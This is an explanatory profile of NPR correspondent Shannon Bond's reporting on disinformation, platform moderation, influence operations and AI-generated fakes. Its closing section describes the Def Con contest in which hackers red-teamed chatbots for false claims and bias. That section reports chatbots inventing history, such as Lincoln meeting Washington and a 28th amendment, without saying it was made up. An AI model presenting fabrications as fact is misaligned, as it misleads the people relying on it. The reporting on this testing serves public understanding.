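# Shannon Bond: from Financial Times reporter to NPR correspondent on disinformation and AI politics

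## What did Shannon Bond cover at the Financial Times and as NPR's technology correspondent?

Shannon Bond is an American journalist who reports for NPR, the US public radio network. She joined the Financial Times (FT) in September 2008 and worked there for 11 years as a reporter and editor, first in New York and later in San Francisco. She moved to NPR as a technology correspondent in September 2019 and joined its disinformation team in August 2022. By February 2025 NPR was crediting her as a "power and influence" reporter, and WNIN's *Shannon Bond* describes her current beat as the intersection of technology, politics, power and influence. Bond has a bachelor's degree in psychology and religion from Columbia University and a master's in journalism from Northwestern University's Medill School.

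NPR is a nonprofit that makes news and other programs. Much of its audience hears them through member stations, the local public radio stations that broadcast and republish its reporting, so a single Bond story can appear on dozens of websites, sometimes under slightly different headlines. Connecticut Public, for instance, carries Bond's radio report *'Disinformation Dozen' — Just 12 People — Behind Bulk Of Vaccine Falsities Online* (2021) alongside a notice that Congress has ended all funding for public media.

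NPR's ethics rules keep reporters' opinions out of the news. In NPR's *Social Media Reminder* (2018), standards editor Mark Memmott quoted the ethics handbook's rule that staff should not post a personal view on a controversial issue if they could not say the same thing on air, and added that a retweet may look like an endorsement. The network loosened the code in July 2021. Staff may now speak up for values such as a free press or freedom from discrimination, and may march for them if they are not covering the march, but they still may not rally for a candidate or a particular bill. Reporters covering the news must "stick to reporting and analysis", according to a rule that public editor Kelly McBride quoted in her column (NPR, 2021). So when someone in a Bond story calls a company reckless, that person is making the judgement. Her record can show which subjects she took up, whom she contacted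 and how hard she tested what they told her.

Misinformation is false or misleading information, whatever the intent of the person spreading it, and disinformation is the subset that someone spreads in order to deceive. Your Local Epidemiologist, a public-health newsletter, instead uses "misinformation" only for cases without malicious intent. The choice matters in news stories because "disinformation" amounts to an accusation of lying, and a reporter can usually show that a claim is false much more easily than that the speaker knew it was false.

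### The Financial Times, 2008–2019

Bond started at the FT straight out of journalism school on September 15, 2008, the day the investment bank Lehman Brothers filed for bankruptcy. The date comes from NPR's hiring notice, which journalism professor Chris Roush published on a trade site (*NPR hires FT's Bond as tech correspondent*).

Bond's beat at the Financial Times changed often. An older NPR biography, WITH Radio's *Shannon Bond*, lists the media, beverage and tobacco industries, the Occupy Wall Street protests, student debt, New York City politics and emerging markets. At one point the paper moved her from a general assignment job covering consumer goods to US media and marketing correspondent. Adweek's *Financial Times Names Media Reporter* quoted the FT's US managing editor, Martin Dickson, praising her range, "from the marijuana business to Starbucks". Her last beat at the paper was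 technology, which she covered from San Francisco.

One article from Bond's New York years survives in long quotations. In September 2012, a year after activists occupied a park near Wall Street to protest inequality and the power of banks, she asked in the FT what had become of them. Occupy was "not a political movement", she wrote, but a loose affiliation of largely autonomous interest groups. The Independent's *Is Occupy dead?* (2012) reproduced her two explanations. The first was that Occupy welcomed everyone, from anarchists to ageing hippies, and made decisions by consensus, so its many demands never merged into one. The second was that it feared unions, the Democratic Party or rich donors would co-opt it, and resisting them left it on the fringes. Bond presented her own analysis more openly in this article than in most of her later NPR work.

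In August 2018, while covering technology for the FT, Bond interviewed Dara Khosrowshahi, who had been Uber's chief executive for a year and had inherited a string of scandals. Khosrowshahi said the work on Uber's culture was incomplete and would take years, Smart Cities Dive reported. He also talked about turning Uber into a general transport hub, with car ownership as its real competitor. Other coverage paid more attention to the business plan. Bach (2018), in *Uber Plans Shift to E-Bikes and Scooters for Short, Inner-City Rides*, reported Khosrowshahi's remarks to the FT, apparently from the same conversation, about moving short city trips from cars to two-wheelers. The hiring notice also lists interviews from these years with the writer and actor Lena Dunham and with Marty Baron, then editor of the Washington Post.

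Bond also co-hosted *FT Alphachat*, a weekly podcast on business and economics that the FT made in New York. The FT promised listeners "more wonkiness, humour and irreverence" than they would find elsewhere. The conversational show had a new theme and new guests each week, and it gave Bond audio experience before she moved to radio.

### Technology for NPR, 2019–2022

Bond started at NPR on September 16, 2019, and worked briefly on the business desk in Washington before moving to San Francisco. Much of her work was daily news about what a company had just done and who objected.

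Bond continued to cover Uber, now with more attention to its drivers. WNYC's *Shannon Bond*, the New York station's running list of her broadcasts, includes a November 6, 2019 story about drivers who went to the homes of Uber's big investors. They were angry that the company had made a few people very rich while it rejected a labor law that would extend protections to millions. According to WNYC, Bond reported on May 5, 2020 that California was suing Uber and its rival Lyft, accusing them of flouting labor law in how they classified drivers. The next day she reported that Uber was cutting 3,700 jobs because of the pandemic. That same week she took listeners' questions about what benefits were available to gig workers, the people who take driving or shopping jobs through an app.

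Bond also covered political advertising that first autumn. Facebook did not fact-check political ads, and Senator Elizabeth Warren, then running for president, protested by buying one that falsely said the company and its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, had endorsed President Trump. Bond reported on Warren's ad on October 13, 2019. By October 30 she was reporting that Facebook employees wanted political ads held to the same standards as other ads, and that Twitter would stop running political ads. On November 9, 2021, she reported that Facebook would stop letting advertisers target people by their presumed interest in politics, religion or race, starting in January (WNYC).

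In October 2019, Bond also covered an early example of what would become her main subject. Facebook took down accounts used in influence operations, which are organised efforts, often covert and state-backed, to sway opinion. It tied the accounts to Yevgeny Prigozhin, the Russian businessman whom US prosecutors had indicted over the "troll factory" that meddled in the 2016 election.

Then the pandemic changed how platforms (online services such as Facebook, X or YouTube that carry users' posts) moderated content, meaning how they decided which posts to remove, label or limit. Technology companies sent workers home in March 2020 and handed more of this job to software. Bond's March 31 story, in WNYC's list, reported that Facebook and YouTube had warned that the software would make more mistakes. The posts it now had to catch included dangerous health claims.

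### Twelve people and most of the vaccine hoaxes

In May 2021 Bond published *Just 12 people are behind most vaccine hoaxes on social media*, on the web and as a radio report. The number came from the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a nonprofit that campaigns against online hate and misinformation. Its chief executive, Imran Ahmed, told Bond that a "Disinformation Dozen" produced 65% of the shares of anti-vaccine misinformation on social media. The twelve included anti-vaccine activists, physicians and sellers of supplements.

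Bond asked why the platforms had not shut the accounts down. It was partly because users evaded the rules. Ahmed described people in videos who held up a V sign instead of saying "vaccine". Robert F. Kennedy Jr., one of the twelve, had lost his Instagram account in February but kept his Facebook page, where he posted "unicorns and kitty cat pictures" to stay out of trouble and advertised a newsletter containing the claims that Facebook would not allow. Kennedy told NPR that he had never posted misinformation and that Facebook was censoring him. Twitter told Bond that it banned harmful falsehoods about vaccines but treated negative sentiment about them as opinion.

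The story had an effect within a day. Facebook found new violations after NPR's reporting, according to the web version, which WHYY carries in full with a May 14 update. By then the company had removed 16 accounts belonging to the twelve from Facebook or Instagram and restricted 22 others. NPR disclosed, in print and on air, that Facebook was one of its financial supporters.

The Center for Countering Digital Hate and a partner group, Anti-Vax Watch, released *Disinformation Dozen* (2021) on March 24, the week the heads of Facebook, Twitter and Google were due before a House committee. *Disinformation Dozen* called on the companies to remove all twelve. The researchers first picked the twelve for their large followings, heavy output or fast growth. They then collected 483 pieces of anti-vaccine content from links posted in 30 anti-vaccine Facebook groups between February 1 and March 16, and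 marked each piece that featured one of the twelve or came from a website tied to them. They used CrowdTangle, Facebook's own analytics tool, to count how often people had posted or shared those links anywhere on Facebook. For Twitter, they searched for tweets by anti-vaccine keywords and by known accounts.

| Platform | Posts, shares or tweets counted | Linked to the twelve | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
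| Facebook | 689,404 | 503,896 | 73.1% |
| Twitter | 123,494 | 21,351 | 17.3% |
| Both together | 812,898 | 525,247 | 64.6% |

The well-known 65% figure is in the bottom row. It is high because the Facebook count is more than five times the Twitter count. On Twitter alone, the twelve featured in about one in six anti-vaccine tweets, and the calculation included no Instagram posts. Bond nevertheless said on the radio that researchers had found the twelve responsible for the bulk of anti-vaccine content on "Facebook, Instagram and Twitter". The study does not support that claim for Twitter or Instagram taken separately.

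The company also disputed the center's figure for Facebook. It told NPR in May that the center's criteria for choosing posts were unclear. In August, its vice president for content policy argued in *How We're Taking Action Against Vaccine Misinformation Superspreaders* that 483 items from 30 groups, some with as few as 2,500 members, could not represent the hundreds of millions of posts about COVID-19 vaccines (Bickert, 2021). Bickert added that the center had not explained how it chose the groups or what it counted as "anti-vax", and that by Facebook's own figures the twelve accounted for about 0.05% of all views of vaccine-related content on the platform.

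Ahmed (2021) replied the same day, in *Fact-Checking Facebook's Latest Disinformation Campaign*, that the 0.05% figure was irrelevant because it was a percentage of all posts about vaccines, while the study was about vaccine misinformation. The figure also left out ordinary users who reposted the twelve's videos and images. Facebook had still not said how many people had seen vaccine misinformation, which could have settled the dispute.

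Ahmed had the stronger argument about the 0.05% figure. One percentage measured shares of anti-vaccine links and the other measured views of all vaccine content, so they could both be true. But Ahmed's reply about the sampling was inadequate. It pointed to the 689,000 posts and shares, but those were shares of the same 483 items, so they don't broaden the sample. Ahmed did say that the 30 groups were dedicated to spreading vaccine misinformation, which explains why the researchers looked there but not why they chose those 30. The method also counted only links, so the Facebook sample excluded rumors that people typed from memory and favored people with popular websites.

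Some later disclosures from inside Facebook supported the study, while others raised doubts about it. In November 2021 Ahmed (2021), in *Statement for the Record*, told a House subcommittee that documents leaked by the whistleblower Frances Haugen showed Facebook's own researchers reaching largely the same result. Press accounts of internal Facebook research, which the center had cited in March, similarly reported that 111 people had contributed half the vaccine-hesitant content in the user segment that had the most of it. This supports the idea that a few people did much of the posting, but doesn't show that they were these twelve. The Daily Caller News Foundation, a conservative outlet, reported on emails obtained by the House Judiciary Committee in which Facebook doubted the study's accuracy while the White House was using it to press for removals.

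The data support a narrower claim than the headline, which is that twelve well-known people were behind most of the sharing of a set of links that circulated in 30 anti-vaccine Facebook groups. Bond's web story reported Facebook's objection in one sentence, but the radio version left it out. Neither version gave the sample size or mentioned that the center was itself campaigning to have the twelve removed.

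### Musk's bid for Twitter

In 2022 the fight over who decides what stays online became a story about Elon Musk's bid for Twitter, which WNYC's list covers almost week by week. On April 25 Twitter agreed to sell to Musk, the head of Tesla and SpaceX, for about $44 billion. On May 10 Bond reported that Musk would reverse Twitter's ban on Donald Trump, which Musk called a mistake. Three days later Musk put the deal on hold, saying he needed proof that fake accounts made up less than 5% of users. Bond's May 18 story raised the possibility that he was just seeking a lower price. On July 8 Musk announced that he would not buy the company, and Twitter said it would take him to court.

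Two other stories from that spring were closer to the subject of Bond's next job. One was an investigation of computer-generated faces on LinkedIn. The other, in May, was about the Disinformation Governance Board, which the Department of Homeland Security had set up to coordinate its work against false information and then paused after three weeks. Bond interviewed Nina Jankowicz, the researcher hired to lead the board, who said that disinformation about it had brought it down.

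## What did she report as NPR's disinformation correspondent?

On July 15, 2022, about two months after the Department of Homeland Security paused its board, NPR announced a permanent reporting team on disinformation. The network had set up a small temporary team not long after the January 6, 2021 riot at the US Capitol. That group had spent a year and a half on election falsehoods, COVID-19 and the role of the platforms. The permanent team had three reporters and an editor:

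- Bond, from the technology beat.
- Lisa Hagen, from the Atlanta member station WABE, who had co-hosted a Pulitzer-winning podcast about the most radical wing of the gun rights movement.
- Huo Jingnan, a data specialist who had been an associate producer with NPR's investigations team.
- Brett Neely, the editor, who had led NPR's coverage of voting rights and election security.

Their job was to find original stories and work with the many reporters at NPR and member stations whose beats touched on disinformation. Bond started on August 1 but kept helping the business desk with breaking technology news while a colleague was on a fellowship.

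### NPR's reasons and its critics

Nancy Barnes, then NPR's head of news, traced her interest in disinformation to a 2019 conference presentation on its use to destabilize democracies. She told NPR's public editor's office that without a trusted, shared set of facts, "we are doomed as a democracy" (*Documenting Dr. Fauci's career*, 2022). Neely said the team would focus on deliberate deception. He added that lawyers get involved because the subjects of these stories often lie and often sue.

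Conservative writers attacked the team within days, partly over public money. *NPR Announces Team to Cover "Disinformation Crisis"* (Murphy, 2022) reported that John Cooper of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, joked that one government-funded agency had shut its disinformation board and another had set one up. *NPR Forms Its Own 'Ministry of Truth,' Launches 'Disinformation Reporting Team'* (Kangadis, 2022) gave the team the nickname critics had already used for the federal board.

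The critics disagreed about how much public money NPR receives. Murphy wrote that the US government largely funds it. The Washington Stand's *FACT CHECK* (2022), the most detailed of the attacks, put direct federal funding at under 1% of NPR's budget and indirect public funding, through grants to local stations, at almost 10%. The comparison with the federal board is also weak because NPR's reporters have no authority over other people's speech.

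The critics had a better case when they argued that NPR would apply the label politically. During the 2020 campaign, NPR passed over the New York Post's story about a laptop belonging to Joe Biden's son Hunter. Terence Samuel, an NPR news executive, said the network did not want to waste time on "pure distractions". The New York Times and the Washington Post authenticated the laptop in March 2022, and four months later Samuel co-signed the announcement of the disinformation team. Fox News' *Conservatives, journalists criticize NPR's new disinformation reporting team* carried the complaint. NPR's own examples of the problem were lies about the 2020 election, anti-vaccine activism and climate-change denial, all of which were more popular on the right by then. But Barnes said NPR's reporters had seen disinformation across the political spectrum in 2020.

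Murphy and The Washington Stand based their attacks on NPR's past conduct, including a January 2022 report about masks at the Supreme Court that the justices involved denied. Neither cited any of Bond's stories. In a column, the public editor answered a listener who had asked how NPR picked the team, saying its members were chosen for their experience in technology, investigations and data. The column didn't address the attacks.

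The wider complaint came up again in April 2024, this time from Uri Berliner, a senior NPR editor. He wrote in The Free Press' *I've Been at NPR for 25 Years* (2024) that NPR had lost its open-minded spirit and that advocacy had taken off there with Donald Trump's election. NPR (2024) reported that its top news executive defended the network's journalism and its commitment to a range of views. Berliner was writing about NPR as a whole, so his essay is not evidence about Bond's work.

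### War footage and a letter on TikTok

Three days after Hamas attacked Israel on October 7, 2023, Bond published a guide to the false material already circulating, NPR's *Video game clips and old videos are flooding social media* (2023). Her examples included a clip of a helicopter "shot down by Hamas" that came from the video game Arma 3, a video of an attack on an "Israeli woman" filmed in Guatemala in 2015, and a fake White House memo announcing $8 billion in military aid to Israel. The co-chair of Republicans Overseas Israel posted a video of a man with a baby and described them as a terrorist and a kidnapped child. The clip had been on TikTok since August, and nothing in it showed that the man was a terrorist or that the child had been kidnapped. It had a million views on X and stayed up with a user-written correction attached.

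Each of these debunkings is easy to check. Bond had less evidence for her broader claim that X had become a particular center for bogus material. She pointed out that Musk had cut the staff who policed the site, that paying accounts got extra reach and could earn advertising money, and that Musk had recommended two accounts with a record of spurious posts. Those are good reasons to expect more falsehoods on X, but she gave no count comparing it with other platforms. Most of the examples are better described as misinformation than disinformation, since nobody knew who had first miscaptioned the clips or why.

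In November 2023, many outlets reported that young people on TikTok were making a 2002 letter by Osama bin Laden go viral. Bond and Odette Yousef, NPR's extremism correspondent, reported that TikTok had counted fewer than 300 videos under the main hashtag, with about 2 million views in total, before an influencer on X compiled some of the videos in a post. After the post and the news coverage, views rose to 13 million. The reporters also found that one of the earliest videos came from a user with under 400 followers, and Bond said there was no evidence yet of a coordinated campaign (Yousef and Bond, 2023, *Did a letter written by Osama bin Laden really go viral*, on NPR's evening news program).

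A companion article, NPR's *The story behind the Osama bin Laden videos on TikTok* (2023), compared the 2 million views with the 137 million that travel videos had drawn in a recent 24-hour period. It concluded that the letter videos did not appear to have ever gone viral. Bond was more careful on air, saying that some videos about the letter did not use the hashtag, that the figures came from TikTok itself, and that outsiders could not properly check them. TikTok was already under attack over antisemitic content and had strong reason to prefer a small number. Still, even if the figures were a large undercount, the videos' audience would be tiny for a service with 1.6 billion monthly users, and most of the hashtag's views came after the alarm about the videos.

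### Influence operations from Russia and China

Moldova, a small country between Romania and Ukraine, appears repeatedly in Bond's reporting on Russia. In March 2023, she quoted a Moldovan observer who said Russian propaganda aims first to confuse people and only then, if at all, to win their trust (Bond, 2023). Her Cameo story a year later describes a good example of this method.

Cameo is an app that lets anyone pay a celebrity to record a personal message. In September 2023, a video appeared on TikTok in which Lindsay Lohan, Dolph Lundgren and other performers greeted Moldova's pro-European president, Maia Sandu, then repeated a phrase in halting Russian meaning "Let's get rid of Sandu". Victoria Olari of the Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab, which investigates online influence campaigns, noticed the video in her own feed. The lab published its findings in *US celebrities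 unwittingly recruited to undermine Moldova's president* (2024) about two weeks before Bond's story.

Bond added the performers' side. A representative of the actor Mark Dacascos told her that the request came from a user called "Mandy", who said that Sandu was becoming a stuntwoman. Eric Roberts called the trick "a terrifying scam". Cameo said such tricks broke its rules but would not say whether it was investigating. The video had hundreds of thousands of views, and Russian media picked it up. Olari did not attribute it to any person or group, and neither did Bond (2024) in *Cameo is being used for political propaganda*. The footage was real, so software that detects deepfakes (AI-made or AI-altered media showing people saying or doing what they did not) would not have helped.

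When covering larger operations, Bond relied more on information from companies and governments. In August 2023 she reported that Meta, Facebook's parent, had removed Chinese and Russian networks of fake accounts that it ranked among the biggest it had ever taken down, according to WNYC's list of her stories. Her June 2024 NPR overview, *This is what Russian propaganda looks like in 2024*, described Doppelganger, a campaign that cloned the websites of outlets such as The Guardian, Der Spiegel and Fox News. The US Treasury had sanctioned two Russian companies over the campaign, saying they worked at the direction of the Russian presidential administration. NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, had tied 167 fake local news sites to a former Florida deputy sheriff living in Moscow. By then, some operators were using AI to write and translate.

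Bond also asked whether foreign propaganda worked, a question reporters covering it often skip. Researchers told her that many of the exposed operations had not reached large audiences of real people. Andy Carvin of DFRLab compared them to cheap goods made in bulk in the hope that one would sell, and warned against seeing Russia behind every argument online. That September, Bond joined an NPR podcast discussion of US indictments that accused Russian agents of, among other things, paying right-wing influencers, which would give the agents access to an existing audience.

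### Robert F. Kennedy Jr.'s campaign

In July 2023 Bond reported again on Robert F. Kennedy Jr., one of the twelve people in her 2021 vaccine story, who was now challenging President Biden for the Democratic nomination. Her NPR story *RFK Jr. is building a presidential campaign around conspiracy theories* (2023) reviewed what he had been telling podcasters, including that Wi-Fi causes cancer and that antidepressants are to blame for school shootings. Bond wrote in her own voice that no credible evidence supports these claims, or his older one that vaccines cause autism.

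Bond's best fact-check in the story was of Kennedy's 2021 claim to NPR that social media bans had cost him "hundreds of thousands of dollars" in donations. She looked up the tax filings of his organization, Children's Health Defense, and found that its revenue had risen from $3 million in 2019 to $7 million in 2020 and $16 million in 2021. She wrote that the filings "show otherwise", which goes slightly too far. The organization's revenue grew while the platforms were restricting it, but it might have raised still more without the bans.

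Kennedy's campaign did not answer NPR's questions, so Bond took his side from his speeches and interviews. She also quoted three researchers and Paul Offit, a vaccine expert and longtime opponent of Kennedy. She did not quote a supporter, who could have explained his appeal firsthand. She avoided calling Kennedy's claims disinformation, though, and much of the story suggests he believes them.

### The fight over countering falsehoods

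Bond relied on a fairly small group of experts. DFRLab staff appear in her stories on the Gaza war, Cameo and Russia, and analysts from the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a nonprofit that studies extremism, appear in her stories on the war and Kennedy. From 2023 Republicans were accusing researchers in this field of helping the government to censor conservatives, so Bond was covering a political attack on the kind of people she used as sources.

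In the central case, the Republican attorneys general of Missouri and Louisiana sued the Biden administration for urging platforms to act against posts about vaccines, elections and other subjects. On July 4, 2023, District Judge Terry Doughty issued a preliminary injunction, an order that applies while a case continues. The order barred several agencies from flagging posts that the First Amendment protects or pressing platforms to remove them. It also barred them from working with outside research groups, including the Stanford Internet Observatory. Officials could still contact platforms about crimes, national security threats and foreign interference in elections.

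WNYC lists NPR's explainer *U.S. is barred from combating disinformation on social media* (2023) among Bond's stories. The headline was too strong, because the court order covered protected speech, whether true or false, and still let officials promote the government's views in public. The article was more balanced, though it quoted nobody who welcomed the order. Evelyn Douek of Stanford Law School called the ruling far too broad but said it was legitimate to ask about the government's dealings with platforms. Mark MacCarthy of the Brookings Institution found the judge's tone "apocalyptic" but thought the free speech issues were real.

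In September a federal appeals court upheld the injunction but narrowed it to the White House, the surgeon general, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention and the FBI. In NPR's *Appeals court slaps Biden administration for contact with social media companies* (2023), Bond quoted the judges' finding that officials had coerced and threatened the companies, and noted that Republican presidents had nominated all three judges. She also wrote that the Trump administration had contacted platforms about posts it disliked.

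Researchers also faced lawsuits. In the summer of 2023, X sued the Center for Countering Digital Hate, the group behind the "Disinformation Dozen" study, accusing it of scraping data and cherry-picking posts to scare off advertisers. The center had reported that Twitter took no action on 99 of 100 hateful tweets it flagged, and Ahmed said Musk was trying to "shoot the messenger". Bond set out both positions in NPR's *Elon Musk sues disinformation researchers, claiming they are driving away advertisers* (2023). But she repeated her earlier mistake about the 2021 study, extending its overall result to Twitter and Instagram. The error mattered more than it had in 2021 because the center's accuracy was now part of the dispute.

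Federal judge Charles Breyer dismissed the suit in March 2024. Allyn (2024) reported for NPR in *Judge dismisses Elon Musk's suit against hate speech researchers* that the center's reports were protected speech. Breyer found that X had sued to punish criticism, which California law forbids, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Judge dismisses Elon Musk's lawsuit against anti-hate watchdog on free-speech grounds* (2024).

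In June 2024 Bond reported that the Stanford Internet Observatory had lost its founding director, Alex Stamos, and that the university had not renewed the contract of its research manager, Renée DiResta. The newsletter Platformer, which broke the news, said the remaining staff had been told to look for other jobs. Stanford denied that it was dismantling the group and said its work on child safety and other subjects would continue. Jim Jordan, the Republican chair of the House Judiciary Committee, celebrated with "Free speech wins again!"

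In *A major disinformation research team's future is uncertain after political attacks*, Bond (2024) described lawsuits, subpoenas and harassment that had cost Stanford and other institutions millions of dollars in legal fees. She also cited a Washington Post report that the Stanford Internet Observatory was struggling to raise money in a hostile climate. The pressure was real and probably contributed to Stanford's decision to let DiResta go, but the university did not give a reason, and Bond had no account from the people who made the decision. Her headline says the team's future was uncertain after the attacks, not that the attacks were the cause.

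Nine days later the Supreme Court voted six to three to end the injunction. Justice Amy Coney Barrett wrote that the states and other plaintiffs lacked standing, the legal right to bring the suit, according to AP's *Supreme Court sides with Biden administration over COVID-era social media dispute* (2024). The court therefore never decided whether officials had broken the law. In *Supreme Court allows White House to request removal of misinformation on social media* (2024), NPR's legal correspondent, Totenberg, called the ruling procedural but also a "stark repudiation" of lower courts eager to embrace conspiracy theories, which is more pointed than anything in Bond's own court stories.

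The Trump administration's Justice Department settled the case in March 2026, giving the states part of what they wanted. Doughty signed a decree that stops the surgeon general, the CDC and the federal cybersecurity agency from threatening to punish platforms unless they suppress protected speech. First Amendment Encyclopedia's *Missouri v. Biden, Consent Decree (2026)* (2026) describes the ban as permanent, while Particle News' *Judge approves 10-year decree curbing federal pressure on social media* reports that it lasts ten years and covers only the plaintiffs' own accounts. Officials may still send platforms information and say publicly that a post is wrong. Both sides agreed that labeling speech "misinformation" or "disinformation" does not remove its constitutional protection.

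## How did she report on AI-generated fakes and chatbots before 2025?

In March 2022, four months before she joined the disinformation team, Bond published an investigation of fake people on LinkedIn. Over the next three years she reported on generative AI (software that produces text, images, audio or video on request) as its uses expanded from still portraits to cloned voices, campaign videos and chatbots.

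### Computer-generated faces on LinkedIn

The investigation began when Renée DiResta, then at the Stanford Internet Observatory, got a LinkedIn message from a "Keenan Ramsey" pitching office communications software. DiResta had studied propaganda accounts for years, and the profile picture looked wrong to her. Ramsey wore only one earring, bits of her hair disappeared and reappeared, and her eyes were right in the middle of the image.

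These are typical flaws of a generative adversarial network, or GAN, a technique that dates from 2014. One neural network produces faces while a second tries to tell them from real photographs, and training each against the other makes the faces more lifelike. The process doesn't guarantee that a pair of earrings will match. Developers also tended to train face generators on photographs cropped so that the eyes fell at the same point, so the eyes in the fakes fell there too.

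DiResta and her colleague Josh Goldstein searched for similar profiles and found more than 1,000 within a few weeks, according to NPR's *That smiling LinkedIn profile face might be a computer-generated fake* (2022). NPR then checked the biographies. RingCentral, the software company that Ramsey named as her employer, had no record of her, and neither did New York University, where she claimed a degree. NPR asked 28 universities about 57 of the profiles. None of the 21 that replied could find any of the supposed graduates. These checks are better evidence than the earrings, since a strange photo might just be badly edited.

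Many of the accounts seemed to exist to find customers. The fake person sent the first message, and a real salesperson took over if someone answered. Companies could reach more people this way without hiring staff or hitting LinkedIn's limits on messages. The profiles listed more than 70 businesses as employers. Several of those businesses told NPR they had hired outside marketers but never approved computer-generated faces. One marketing firm, Renova Digital, had advertised two "fully branded avatar profiles" with unlimited messages for $1,300 a month. It removed the offer from its website after NPR asked about it. NPR could not establish who had made the profiles and found nothing illegal.

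LinkedIn said it had investigated and removed the profiles that broke its rules, but gave no details of how. It also took down the pages of two companies that sold this kind of marketing. LinkedIn had removed more than 15 million fake accounts in the first half of 2021, most of them at signup. The thousand that DiResta and Goldstein found had evaded these removals, but were few by comparison.

In Bond's story, Hany Farid, a digital forensics expert at the University of California, Berkeley, called the LinkedIn faces "the canary in the coal mine" and said he expected video deepfakes of specific people to come next. He had co-written a study in which people did no better than chance at telling computer-made faces from real ones. That July, in an interview with Bond carried by Iowa Public Radio (2022), he said the only hope was technology that would keep the tools for making such fakes out of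 the hands of amateurs.

### Eight minutes and $11

By the following March, amateurs could make deepfakes. Bond's NPR story *It takes a few dollars and 8 minutes to create a deepfake* (2023) described how Ethan Mollick, a business professor at the University of Pennsylvania, made a fake video of himself lecturing. He asked ChatGPT to write a short talk in his style and gave a voice-cloning program a minute of himself talking about something like cheese. He then put the resulting audio and a photo into a third program, which animated his mouth and eyes. The video took eight minutes to make and cost $11.

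Other people in the story worried about volume. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, said a bad actor could now make "unimaginable amounts" of plausible misinformation. Goldstein, who had moved to Georgetown University, called language models "a natural tool for propagandists" because they write original text quickly and cheaply, even for someone who is not fluent in English. Bond added that researchers had not yet found an influence operation that used generated text, though they have since found many. According to Abdiaziz Ahmed's *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms* (2026), OpenAI reported in October 2026 that it had stopped an Iranian effort to place almost 100 fabricated articles, by seven imaginary reporters, in small and medium-sized news outlets.

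Three days after the story came out, NPR's Miles Parks asked Bond on air why this time was different, since experts had warned about deepfakes before every election and they had never been much of a problem. Bond answered that the tools had improved a lot and, crucially, that the public could now use them (NPR, 2023). That was a sound reason to expect more fakes, but a weaker reason to expect them to fool voters.

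### Calling real recordings fake

In May 2023 Bond reported on people who claimed that real recordings were fake. The family of a man who died in a Tesla had sued the company, citing a 2016 conference video in which Elon Musk said its cars could already drive themselves more safely than a person. Tesla's lawyers replied that Musk, like many public figures, was the subject of many deepfakes. The video had been on YouTube for nearly seven years. Judge Evette Pennypacker called the argument "deeply troubling" and ordered Musk to testify under oath. Two January 6 defendants had also suggested that footage of them at the Capitol might be AI-made, but both were convicted. NPR's *People are trying to claim real videos are deepfakes* (2023) covers all three cases, and the author page at KUOW, a Seattle member station, confirms that Bond wrote it.

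The law professors Bobby Chesney and Danielle Citron had named this problem the "liar's dividend" in 2018. A liar can dismiss a real recording as fake as long as a fake is plausible. When a convincing forgery took a film studio, anyone who disowned a recording had to explain who would have gone to the trouble, but once a professor can make one during a coffee break, almost anybody could have done it. The denial also depends on an audience that knows how easy faking has become, so stories like Bond's piece on Mollick make it a little more believable.

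Riana Pfefferkorn of the Stanford Internet Observatory expected courts to hear more false claims that real evidence was fake than attempts to introduce fake evidence. She was fairly calm about both, since judges have long dealt with forged signatures and doctored photographs. Her main concern was that if juries came to expect proof that every video is authentic, the side with the genuine video would have to pay for experts, whom some people can't afford.

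Her forecast has held up so far. In June 2026, Starling Lab (2026) reported that courts still reject the "deepfake defense" when no evidence supports it, and that deepfakes do not seem to be common in court. Pfefferkorn now worries that technology for proving where a file came from could disadvantage people without access to it. Jurors may be harder to reassure than judges. In November 2025, University of Colorado Boulder (2025) quoted a warning that jurors would give "little or no weight to authentic footage".

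### A campaign video, a hacking contest and a label

Later that month Bond covered fake images of an explosion at the Pentagon, probably AI-made, that briefly sent the stock market lower. In June 2023 Florida governor Ron DeSantis's presidential campaign posted a video attacking Donald Trump for supporting Anthony Fauci, the government scientist whom many Republicans blamed for pandemic restrictions. The video included a collage of three real pictures of Trump and Fauci and three that showed them embracing and appeared to be AI-generated. Bond acknowledged in NPR's *DeSantis campaign shares apparent AI-generated fake images of Trump and Fauci* (2023) that the news agency AFP had spotted the fakes first. Farid thought mixing them with real photos was "particularly sneaky" because the real ones lent the others credibility.

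Trump's allies in Congress objected. A person familiar with the DeSantis operation, whom Bond did not name, replied that it was a social media post, not an ad, and that Trump's team posted fakes too. Trump had indeed shared a video a month earlier with apparently AI-made voices of DeSantis, Musk, Adolf Hitler and Satan. That video was obviously fake, but the hugging pictures could easily pass for news photographs.

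The signs that gave those pictures away are now outdated. Bond listed blurred hair, unnatural hands and nonsense lettering on the White House backdrop, and Farid told her that such problems would get fixed. In February 2026, Ernesto Calvo, a political scientist at the University of Maryland, told The Texas Tribune (2026) that even well-informed people found it increasingly difficult to tell which videos and images were true.

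For her August story, Bond went to Def Con, a hacker convention in Las Vegas, where more than 2,000 people spent three days trying to make eight leading chatbots misbehave. The contest let anyone willing to queue try "red teaming", which means attacking a system to find its weaknesses. Each contestant had 50 minutes at one of 156 laptops, with a board of 20 challenges. They earned 20 points for getting a chatbot to make false claims about a historical figure and 50 for getting it to show bias against a group of people.

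In New England Public Media's *What happens when thousands of hackers try to break AI chatbots* (2023), Bond recounts trying to break the chatbots herself. One chatbot wrote her a news article about the Great Depression of 1992. Another described Abraham Lincoln meeting George Washington, who died before Lincoln was born. Neither chatbot disclosed that its story was made up. She failed to get the chatbots to defame Taylor Swift or to claim to be human.

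*Defcon Contest Highlights AI Security* reports that other contestants found inconsistent translations, discrimination against a job candidate because of caste, and a 28th amendment to the US Constitution, which has 27. Rumman Chowdhury, one of the organizers, told Bond that language models "can be fickle and they can be unreliable". The contest supported this, but it could not show how often an ordinary user would run into these failures, because the contestants were trying to cause them. Bond's examples were mostly invented facts, bias and leaked private data. She later reported on lawsuits over chatbots' effects on their users.

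Chatbots have become better at resisting some falsehoods since then. The Brennan Center for Justice, a voting-rights nonprofit, tested popular chatbots between February and August 2026 and found that they consistently disputed election conspiracy theories. But Ahmed writes that most could not recognize AI-generated images, audio or video, even when they had made it themselves.

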